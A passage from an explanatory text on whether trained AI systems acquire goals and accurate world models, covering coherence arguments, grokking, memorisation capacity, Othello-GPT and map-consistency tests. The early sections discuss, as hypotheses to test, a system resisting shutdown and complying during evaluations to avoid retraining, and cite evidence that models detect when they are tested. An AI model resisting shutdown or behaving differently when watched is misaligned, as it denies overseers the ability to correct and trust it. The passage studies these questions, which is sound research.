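The choice of environment matters in the same way. A chess program steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent plays. But if the opponent tips over the board, the program does nothing, because it has no preferences about anything outside the game.

A scaffolded system with a harmful goal could be dangerous even if the model inside has no standing preferences, but people can find the goal in the scaffold or the prompt and change it. This may become harder if developers use reinforcement learning to train the model on the results of long tasks, because the network itself could then keep the system pursuing a goal that nobody has written down. Developers could instead reward the work as it is done. On a six-month project, for example, a reviewer could rate each hour of work by how promising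 it looks. The model might then pursue the reviewer's approval and not the project's outcome, though it might also do the project less well.

### Why consistent choices do not settle the matter

Another argument that capable systems must have goals starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. An agent that will pay a coin to exchange a red lamp for a blue one, another to exchange blue for green, and another to exchange green for red can end up with its original lamp and three fewer coins. A capable agent would presumably avoid such losses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's choices between gambles obey a few rules of consistency, it acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Arguments of this kind, known as coherence arguments, conclude that advanced AI systems will behave like agents with goals.

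However, any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on anything. For example, a function could assign 1 to the exact sequence of exchanges that costs the agent its coins and 0 to every other sequence, and the agent would maximise it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives a general version. For any policy π, it defines a reward function R_π that assigns 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to all others. The policy is optimal for R_π whether it belongs to a chess program, a pocket calculator or an agent with a two-entry table. So knowing only that a system maximises some utility function does not help predict what it will do.

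The claim becomes informative if the function can depend only on certain things, such as the colour of the lamp the agent ends up with, but then it may be false. An agent might fetch a red lamp on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, as instructed each day. No function of colour alone that ranks one colour above the other fits both choices, although the agent made no mistake. A function that gives 1 for whichever lamp the user requested would fit both, and it would describe a tool that follows instructions. Coherence arguments cannot show which kind of function describes a trained system, so evidence about the system itself is needed.

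### Observations on which the two sides would differ

When Soares made his argument, language models were poor at long tasks, so he could attribute their apparent lack of wants to their lack of skill. Later models are much better at such tasks, and the two views now lead to different expectations.

One test is to give a system a long task with goal X, then a similar task with goal Y, and then the task of preventing X. On Christiano's account of redirection, its behaviour should follow the instructions each time. If Soares is right that training for long tasks gives a system its own targets, some outcome should keep influencing its choices under all three instructions, and that influence should grow as systems master longer tasks. A system that follows every instruction could still have a hidden preference. Bostrom argues that an agent with a lasting final goal has a reason to prevent changes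 to that goal, so it might comply during a test to avoid retraining. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated.

Comparing training methods would test more directly what causes standing preferences. Suppose two systems are equally good at long tasks, but one learned from human examples and ratings of short steps while the other learned from rewards for final results. If skill at long tasks produces standing preferences, both systems should develop them. If reward across many situations produces them, they should appear mainly in the system trained on results, and their content should resemble what that training rewarded, such as passing automatic tests.

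A system that resists an instruction to stop halfway through a task may have a goal of its own, but it may also be pursuing only the goal it was given. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals, including continued operation, are useful for almost any final goal. A planner without standing preferences might therefore resist shutdown in one task after another, because each supplied goal gives it a reason to keep running. Experimenters could check this by giving the system a task that shutdown would not hinder, or one that it can complete only by switching itself off. If it still resists, the supplied goal cannot explain why.

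## Training experiments on the shift from memorising to general rules

In the ring of five rooms, a table with 120 entries gives the same answers as a map with a search procedure, so training that scores only the answers scores both equally. Even so, networks large enough to store the table sometimes learn a rule instead. Researchers study when this happens by training small networks on puzzles whose rule is already known, so they can hold back test cases that they know the network has never seen.

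### Adding on a clock face

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small tables of calculations. A typical example is addition on a clock face. With seven hours numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 makes 2, because the count restarts after 6. The experimenters train the network repeatedly on some of the possible sums and keep the rest as a test. In some runs the network soon got every training sum right but did no better than chance on the test sums, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After much more training on the same sums, it got the test sums right too. Power and colleagues called this grokking, and found that networks with fewer training examples needed more training to reach it.

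In 2023 Neel Nanda and four colleagues worked out what one such network was computing. It placed the numbers around a circle and added them as angles. With seven numbers, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network stored each angle as a cosine and a sine and combined them using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scored each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the sum, which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other. With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer's neighbours score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network therefore used several circles, on which the numbers advance by different amounts, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

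This procedure doesn't store answers to particular sums, so it works equally well for new ones. It began to form before the test score improved, as Song and Ye recount in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). A more gradual change inside the network eventually produced the sudden jump in the score.

### Why a rule can cost less than a table

It may seem odd that training changes a network that already gets every training example right. But the −log p score keeps improving as the network becomes more confident, and a network can become more confident by enlarging its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many of these experiments also use weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The training program then minimises

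average of −log p + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If two mechanisms in the network both give the right answers, training strengthens the one that produces more confidence for the same size of parameters.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the rule replaces the table of memorised answers because it can fit a large dataset with smaller weights. The table needs larger weights as training examples are added, while the rule for clock addition needs the same weights however many sums it covers. For a handful of examples, the table needs smaller weights than the rule, so there is a critical dataset size at which both need weights of the same size. Performance on unseen sums improves late because the network learns the table faster than the rule.

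To check this reasoning, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed sets of answers. Both were right on the training cases, but only one was also right on the test cases, and training could adjust only how much weight each received. The test score improved late when the fully correct set was more efficient but slower to strengthen. It improved immediately when both sets strengthened equally quickly, and never improved when the fully correct set was less efficient.

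The theory also predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would lose it if training continued on too few examples, because a lookup table is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues found this effect, which nobody had reported before, and called it ungrokking. With a training set near the critical size, they also obtained a network whose test accuracy rose late, and only to 83 per cent. These results are stronger evidence for the theory than its ability to explain grokking after the fact.

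Other work suggests that the long delay is not essential. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to a mismatch between how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the parameters. They used this idea to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in simpler statistical methods such as linear regression. They suggest it may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

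### Larger networks memorise sooner

The cost argument concerns where training ends up, but whether a network memorises first also depends on how fast it memorises and how fast it learns the rule. Song and Ye measured these two speeds separately, using division on a clock face with p hours, where p is prime. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and recorded how many passes through the training problems a network needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy on held-back problems. They then gave networks of the same size an equal number of problems with random answers, which can only be memorised, and recorded how long memorising them took.

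For p = 113 there are 6,328 training problems, and random answers to them would take about 43,000 bits to store. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could hold about 0.785 bits per parameter, so storing the answers would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved the task had slightly fewer parameters than this, which suggests that they used a method more compact than a table of answers.

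Networks somewhat above this size could store the table but still learned the rule without memorising first. Only larger networks showed a delay in every run, starting at around the size where memorising became as fast as learning the rule. Across ten primes, the size at which the two speeds matched predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began almost exactly (a rank correlation of 0.988), although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. Song and Ye's fitted curves also implied that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Their experiments did find cases at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

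Some networks can therefore learn a rule without memorising first. Larger networks memorise sooner because the same data fill a smaller part of their capacity. In these experiments, extra size alone did not favour the rule, although large networks eventually learned it.

### More training, more data and more variety

More training steps, more examples and more varied examples can have different effects on whether a model learns general rules. In the grokking experiments, more steps on a fixed set of sums led the model to learn the general rule. Ungrokking shows the effect of the number of examples, since removing examples of the same task made the model return to memorised answers. To test variety, experimenters must increase the number of different tasks without increasing the total number of examples.

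Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this shift in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a task that resembles working out a shop's prices from its receipts. Each receipt lists the quantities bought and the total, but no prices. A network reads several receipts from one shop and predicts the total on the next. It could recognise the shop and use prices stored during training, or work out the prices from the receipts, which would also succeed in a new shop.

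Every network trained on 128 million sequences, regardless of the number of tasks (the shops in this comparison). With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like an ideal predictor that knows only the training tasks, and it failed on new ones. Above roughly 2,900 tasks, it learned much as it would have from an unlimited supply of tasks, and it could solve new ones. Even at that threshold, each task supplied about 44,000 sequences, so the change came from the variety of tasks and not from a shortage of examples of each one.

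Memorising here means storing the tasks rather than the individual examples. A network that has memorised the shops can handle new receipts, as long as they come from those shops.

Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, further training only brought the network closer to the general rule. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that further training could also move networks away from it. They trained networks on the same kind of regression task, on a classification task, and on estimating the contents of urns from the balls drawn. With a moderate number of tasks, networks first followed the general rule and then lost it. In the urn experiments, networks drifted slowly towards memorising even when the number of tasks was high.

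In grokking, longer training has the opposite effect, and the difference lies in what memorising gains. On a clock face, the table and the rule both get every training sum right, so only their cost separates them. With receipts, a network that knows all the training shops can predict a total after seeing only a few receipts, while one that must work out the prices needs more. Memorising therefore lowers the training error. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance with a formula:

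log odds of memorising over the rule = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's average error is on the training tasks, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α come from fitting the formula to trained networks (α here is unrelated to weight decay). The first term grows with training and the second does not, so a network tends to start with the simpler rule and move towards memorising. More tasks raise ΔC and delay the change. If α were one half, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would make the change take four times as many steps. If there were so many tasks that memorising them barely improved the predictions, ΔL would be close to zero and the change might never happen.

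The formula, which has three fitted constants including one in ΔC, predicted the networks' behaviour very closely in all three settings. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more, which they attribute to a smaller penalty for complexity.

### When the general rule lasts

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, measured how much variety in the training data a network needs to learn a general rule and how much it needs to keep it. Their data resemble records of people wandering through buildings with ten rooms. Each building has its own odds of going from one room to another, and the network predicts the next room from the walk so far.

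With fewer than about 94 buildings, the network learned to recognise the building and use stored odds. With more, it learned to check where the walk went after earlier visits to the current room. This mechanism, called an induction head, works in any building. But if there were fewer than about 7,000 buildings, the network eventually replaced it with stored odds. Above that number, Gibson and colleagues expect the general rule to last indefinitely. They measured the lower threshold directly but extrapolated the upper one from how long the rule lasted as the number of buildings increased. Extrapolating from the share of buildings memorised instead gave about 5,000.

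Two interventions suggest that the lower threshold depends on which mechanism develops faster. Slowing the formation of the induction head, without changing what the network could represent, roughly doubled the threshold. Making memorising easier, by giving part of the network the identity of the current building, raised the threshold tenfold. The upper threshold probably reflects how many buildings the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the memorising mechanism, removing one layer from the part that turns the stored summary into predictions cut the corresponding limit by a factor of ten.

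The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the network and how long it trains. A network that can solve new tasks at the end of one training run might lose that ability in a longer one, and a larger network might need more variety to keep it.

More data of the same kind may not help at all. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. A trigger word appears twice in a sequence, and the network must repeat the word that followed its first appearance. In training, the number of irrelevant words before the first trigger always equals the number between the word to copy and the second trigger. If that number is 4, the word to copy is sixth and the second trigger is eleventh. The network can get every training example right either by matching the triggers, as an induction head does, or by always copying the word in the middle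 position. But if a test sequence has 2 irrelevant words before the first trigger and 6 in the later gap, the word to copy is fourth and the second trigger is still eleventh. Copying the sixth word then gives the wrong answer.

The theorem measures variety in gap length by a ratio R. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ, R is the largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ divided by the sum of all such values. If every gap is 10, R is 1. If gaps are spread evenly from 10 to 19, R is about 0.14, and from 10 to 100 it is about 0.04. The network learns to match the triggers when R is low enough, but if R is too high, it fails on some sequences with unequal gaps, even with unlimited training data. The threshold falls in proportion to the number of possible trigger words, so the gaps must vary more when there are more triggers.

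The proof covers a one-layer network whose inputs already include the previous word, trained with one large update to each of two sets of parameters. It is therefore little guide to where the threshold lies for a realistic model. But it shows that a network can fail to learn the intended rule without memorising its examples, because the middle-position method works for words that never appeared together in training and fails only when the spacing changes.

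### What a language model has room to store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about its training data a language model can store. They defined memorisation as the information a model holds about a particular dataset beyond the general patterns behind it. A correct output is not enough to show memorisation, because a model that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100 is" may have stored the answer or calculated it. The researchers therefore trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. As the amount of data increased, the information stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

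At that rate, a model with one billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The table compares this corpus with the storage capacity of models of three sizes. The last column assumes that a model using its knowledge of general patterns needs two bits to store each token.

| Parameters | Capacity in bits | Bits per training token | Share of corpus it could store |
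|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.6 billion | 0.00024 | 0.012% |
| 8 billion | 28.8 billion | 0.0019 | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 0.24 | 12% |

The billion-parameter model has one bit of storage for about every 4,200 tokens, so it cannot store most of its training text. The exact figures are less certain, because the networks whose capacities Morris and colleagues list have at most about seven million parameters, and the calculation assumes that the ratio holds for much larger ones. Capacity also depends on what a network stores and how often that material appears in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li with invented biographies, in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

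A small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. At two bits per token, the billion-parameter model could store 1.8 billion tokens, equivalent to 18,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. That leaves plenty of room for famous passages and for test questions that appear on many websites. A lack of space also does not guarantee that a model will learn rules. For example, no rule gives a stranger's birthday, so a model that has not stored it will get it wrong.

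Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, where general patterns help with prediction. The models memorised until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, they stored less information about individual examples and relied more on reusable patterns. This fits the idea that limited capacity favours general rules, though it does not show which rules the models learned.

### Signs of grokking in a language model's training

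Most grokking experiments repeat a small dataset many times, whereas a language model usually sees most of its training text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed improvement in a model trained the second way, using ten saved versions of OLMoE, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. They matched samples of its training text on mathematics, code, common sense and science with test questions on similar topics.

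The error on different groups of training text levelled off at different times, and performance on each group's matching questions improved after that. The delay was longer for groups whose error levelled off later. The researchers found no point at which the whole model switched from memorising to generalising.

This is weaker evidence of a shift from memorising than the arithmetic experiments provide. Li and colleagues count a text as memorised once the model's error on it is low and stays low. They acknowledge that this can happen before the model has seen the text, so the low error may already come from general patterns. They also group the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, which partly produces the jump in each group's score at that point.

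Their measurements inside the model are more informative. OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. After the error on a group of texts had levelled off, the model increasingly processed different texts in the group through similar sequences of experts. Across the saved versions, this similarity closely tracked the model's test scores, with correlations of at least 0.92 in absolute value. But there were at most ten versions to compare, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. The results suggest that training continued to reorganise the model's processing after the training error had stopped falling, but they do not identify a general rule that replaced memorised examples.

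### From puzzles to web text

In a synthetic task, the designer knows the rule, can count the tasks and can guarantee that a test case is new. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a web corpus, so thresholds such as 94 buildings or 2,900 price lists have no clear equivalent there. Web text also mixes regular patterns with isolated facts, and a topic may appear once or millions of times. A model may therefore learn a rule for arithmetic, a shortcut for some kinds of question and a stored answer for others in the same training run. The small experiments show that each of these outcomes is possible and identify conditions that favour it, but their results are not enough to predict the mixture in a large model.

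A network can also learn a general rule without learning a map. An induction head can predict walks through any building, but before it reads a walk it contains no information about the building's rooms. In this case, a network that has memorised 64 buildings has the better map of them, because it stores the odds of moving between rooms in each one. Gibson and colleagues took the internal summary of a walk in one building and inserted it while the network was reading a walk in another. The network's predictions then followed the first building's odds.

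Clock addition is closer to a map. If the five rooms in the ring are numbered 0 to 4, room D is number 3. Four steps clockwise from D lead to 3 + 4 = 7, which is 2 on a five-hour clock, or room C. A network that has learned this rule can predict where any number of clockwise steps will lead. But it would give the same answer if a door along the way were shut, so researchers have to check its map directly to find out how much of the environment it has captured.

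## Tests of whether sequence models have learned a correct map

Researchers have three main ways to check a network's map. They can read the environment's state from the network's activations and edit that representation, test whether the network's outputs all fit one environment, or train it on a new task and check what assumptions its outputs reflect. A network can do well on one test and badly on another. Most of the studies use small sequence models, which predict the next game move or direction as base models predict the next piece of text.

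### A board inside a network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as E3, D3, C5 gives the occupied squares, but a reader has to work out each disc's current colour.

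In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on the move lists of 20 million random legal Othello games, without giving it the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers retrained the network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings.

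They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. Non-linear probes, which are small networks, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls that this did not impress her, because a powerful probe might extract the list of moves and work out the board itself. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so it could not do as well with just any activations, but this only partly answered the objection.

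In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels for linear probes of a model trained on Othello games. When the labels recorded whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white, the probes classified 99.5 per cent of squares correctly. Linear probes had done worse with the colour labels because a disc is black if it is the current player's on Black's turn or the opponent's on White's turn, and a linear probe cannot combine ownership and turn in this way.

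Both teams edited this information to find out whether the network uses it. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe classified a disc as the other colour, while Nanda and colleagues added their probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12, and Nanda and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.10. The edits by Li and colleagues worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where memorised games would not help.

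Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network which discs the latest move had flipped. The network therefore has information about the current board and the result of a move already made. These experiments did not test whether the network works out the board that a possible move would produce, which a planner would need to do.

### One board from many local rules

Mitchell recounts that in 2024 student researchers studied how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and found many separate rules, each covering a small area. For example, one neuron responded when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied, and it marked B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. It can be wrong if the move trapped discs only along column A, and then other rules have to outweigh it. The students conjectured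 that the network adds up many such rules and has no short general procedure. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions, and doubts that the network could adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it computed the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since the remaining empty squares are increasingly likely to be legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so the network was still using that representation.

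Local rules may also be the best that this kind of network can do. A transformer that updated the board after every move, as a person would, would need one layer per move, up to 60, but Othello-GPT has eight. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe succeeds even on a version with one layer, which is too few for a long calculation.

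In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the claim that such networks learn the board. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching internal features to the board without supervision. They also found that the models had learned very similar features, so the board representation is unlikely to be peculiar to one network. However, networks can represent the board similarly without computing it in a compact way.

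The dispute is partly about what counts as a map. Othello-GPT has one in the broad sense, but probably doesn't if a map must also be compact and carry over to a larger board. In practice, it matters more whether the model's local rules together describe a single consistent environment, which researchers can test from its outputs alone.

### Taxi routes and impossible streets

A model's ability to predict legal moves can be poor evidence that it has learned a correct map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns of 1,000 spaces each until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

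The tests therefore use longer continuations. Two drivers who reach the same intersection by different routes and are going to the same address can take the same routes from there. A model with a consistent map should accept the same continuations after both routes.

Vafa and colleagues tested this on Manhattan, using the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as north or east. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks. For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96 and 99 per cent of each network's routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.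 The table gives the networks' results on the other tests. In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns and had it continue to the destination from there.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Same continuations from same place | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance 1% per turn | Detour chance 10% | Detour chance 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
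| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The probe results alone would suggest that all three networks had learned the city. The networks look much worse on the test of continuations, but that test is strict. The experimenters sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted the pair as a failure if any continuation was acceptable after the first route but not the second. If mismatches were spread evenly, a score of 50 per cent would mean that about one continuation in 44 was mismatched, and a score of 10 per cent about one in 14.

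To see what the inconsistencies looked like, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each network's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their program added a false street only when no real one fit the route. Even the network trained on random walks implied impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. This network made mistakes in about a fifth of the routes, so as a control the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate and drew the map again. The result was much closer to the real Manhattan, which suggests that the network's errors were not just occasional slips by a system with the right map.

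The detours are a version of the blocked-route test in the ring of five rooms. The shortest-route examples contained about 40 items each, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so almost any detour seems to have been enough to make a route invalid. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so this network had never seen how to recover from one.

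The network trained on random walks, which include every kind of turn, performed far better. It also had about 30 times as many examples as the network trained on shortest routes. But the network trained on routes in traffic had ten times as many examples as the shortest-route network and performed no better, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games scored 98 per cent on the continuation test, and at least 97 per cent of its games stayed legal at every rate of random detours. Another network from Li and colleagues, trained on a much smaller set of games from championships, scored zero, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being a detour. A network can therefore have a consistent map of the board even if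 it computes the board from many local rules.

The researchers also tested general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information to fix the seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further clues consistently in only 21 per cent of cases. The best of the eight models did so in 53 per cent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the test shows that a model can give correct final answers and still judge partial information inconsistently.

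### What a network assumes when it learns something new

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed the inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a network uses its map when it learns another task. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data.

To apply the method to the ring, an experimenter assigns each room a colour at random, gives a trained network a few walks labelled with the colour of the room where each one ends, and asks it to label other walks. If the network relies on its map, it should give the same label to every walk that ends in C, whatever the route. The experimenter repeats this with many random colourings and calculates two scores. One measures how similarly the network treats inputs that lead to the same state, and the other measures how well it separates inputs that lead to different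 states. Both scores are 1 for a perfect learner and 0 for an uninformative one.

Vafa and colleagues ran this test on a line of five positions, with steps left and right. A trained transformer's top prediction was always a legal step, but the model scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end at the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart.

Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits in new systems almost perfectly. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

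F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it on force strengths from thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. One depended only on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and did not include the distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, distances and velocities led to Newton's formula every time.

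That comparison is not quite fair, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy sun. No network could work out m₁ from such orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data, which fixes the masses and leaves only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it still produced a nonsensical formula. The poor result in the experiment on our own solar system is the most convincing, because they had scaled the forces there so that the masses cancelled out.

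The network may predict orbits much as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Kepler could predict a planet's path from the shape of its ellipse without using any idea of force, and a network trained only to continue orbits does not need one either.

In Othello, the inductive bias probe showed that the networks had kept information about which next moves were legal rather than the full board. They had more trouble telling apart boards that allow the same next moves than boards that allow different ones. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the resulting board still allowed the correct legal moves.

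This is compatible with the accurate linear probes, because information about the board was available in the network but was not what it relied on first. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes on millions of games to find the board wherever it was in the activations. The inductive bias probe gives a network about 100 examples and does not specify which information it should use. With more examples, earlier training did help. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves identified which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

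Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force experiment on three large general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The researchers tested only five solar systems and did not train the models on the new task, so this is much weaker evidence than the work on the specialised network.

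### Many tasks, one map

In most of these experiments the network trained on a single task, which may not require a full map. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) varied the number of tasks while keeping the same world, the locations of 5,075 real cities. The training data for its small transformers left out the coordinates and contained only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as how far apart two cities are, what angle three cities form, or whether the lines between two pairs of cities cross.

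Networks trained on one kind of question arranged the cities internally in very different ways. Distance questions gave thread-like shapes, for example, and angle questions gave a curved sheet. With two or three kinds of question, the arrangements became much more alike, even between networks that had no kind in common. Similarity rose to about 0.85 on a measure where 1 means the arrangements match. A network trained on all seven kinds showed a recognisable world map in a simple projection of its activations, without a probe trained to find one. Networks could not learn the question about crossing lines on its own, but they learned it when it was paired with any other kind.

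This supports the idea that broad training favours a common map, since fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for a single task. Park then tested whether the seven-task network could add to its map. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trained the network further on questions that included them. After training on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances.

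When the extra training added distance questions to another kind of question, a probe trained on the old cities placed the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large as without the distance questions. A network that had seen Atlantis from the start placed it as well as any other city, so its location does not explain the errors. The extra training seems to have stored the new cities outside the shared map. Park describes the findings as correlational and does not know why distance questions have this effect. If larger models behave the same way, a model could have a good map from its first stage of training and still fail to connect what it learns later to that map.

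### A better map before reinforcement learning

These studies leave open whether a more accurate map makes a system better at reaching goals. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this with a two-by-two-by-two Rubik's cube, which has about 3.67 million states and can always be solved in 11 moves or fewer. They trained one group of transformers only to produce the best moves for a scrambled cube. A second group first learned to predict the colours of all 24 squares after each of a series of random moves, and a third learned both tasks together. Predicting the colours trains a map of both the cube's current state and how moves change it.

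The networks with this additional training held more accurate information about the cube's state and relied on it more. The experimenters replaced that state in the activations with the state of another cube, which was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with the original. These networks then switched more often to a move that suited the substituted cube.

Gupta and colleagues then trained the networks with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise. This improved all the networks, but it helped those with the better map more, especially on difficult scrambles. Networks that learned the colours first did best. Their extra round of training may account for part of the gain, but the networks that learned both tasks together had no extra round and still improved more than the basic ones. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in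 progress on one model and one task. It does not show that the networks planned, because a network could use accurate information about the cube to pick a good move without working out where it leads.

### When a partial map fails a planner

A model can predict well with a partial map because each prediction depends on only part of the state. In the seven-column game, the next disc can go in a column that holds one disc or a column that holds 900, so confusing the two doesn't make a model's next prediction worse. But a planner has to tell them apart to know which will still be open 200 moves later. A predictor also reads the real sequence as it goes along, which can correct its mistakes, while a planner has to build each imagined step on the one before. If a map gives the right result for 99 per cent of single steps and the errors are independent, a sequence of 50 imagined steps is entirely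 right only about 61 per cent of the time.

Planning can also lead an agent to the errors in its map. Suppose an agent's map of the ring includes a nonexistent door from A straight to C. A predictor trained on real walks would almost never need that part of the map, but a planner looking for the shortest way to C would choose the false door every time it started from A. The impossible streets in the Manhattan maps would cause the same problem, because a flyover across the city would look like a shortcut.

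A planner can manage with a flawed map if the task is short and familiar, or if it checks where it is after every step and plans again. Even then, the map must cover the places where the planner's mistakes take it. For long goals, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose choices encode only a poor map must fail at some of them.

The taxi network trained on shortest routes almost always reached the destination, usually by the shortest route, which looks like planning. But a planner with an accurate map would also have found a new route after a wrong turn. The network's failure to do so could come from a faulty map, a lack of search, or both, and its routes alone don't show which.

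## Plans and goals inside game-playing and robot-control agents

Researchers could not tell from the taxi network's routes whether it had searched for a way to the destination. Puzzles and board games make this easier to study, because experimenters know the rules and can compare what a network computes with what it does many moves later. Several game-playing networks compute future moves before making the first one, although nobody built planning into them.

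### A puzzle that punishes hasty moves

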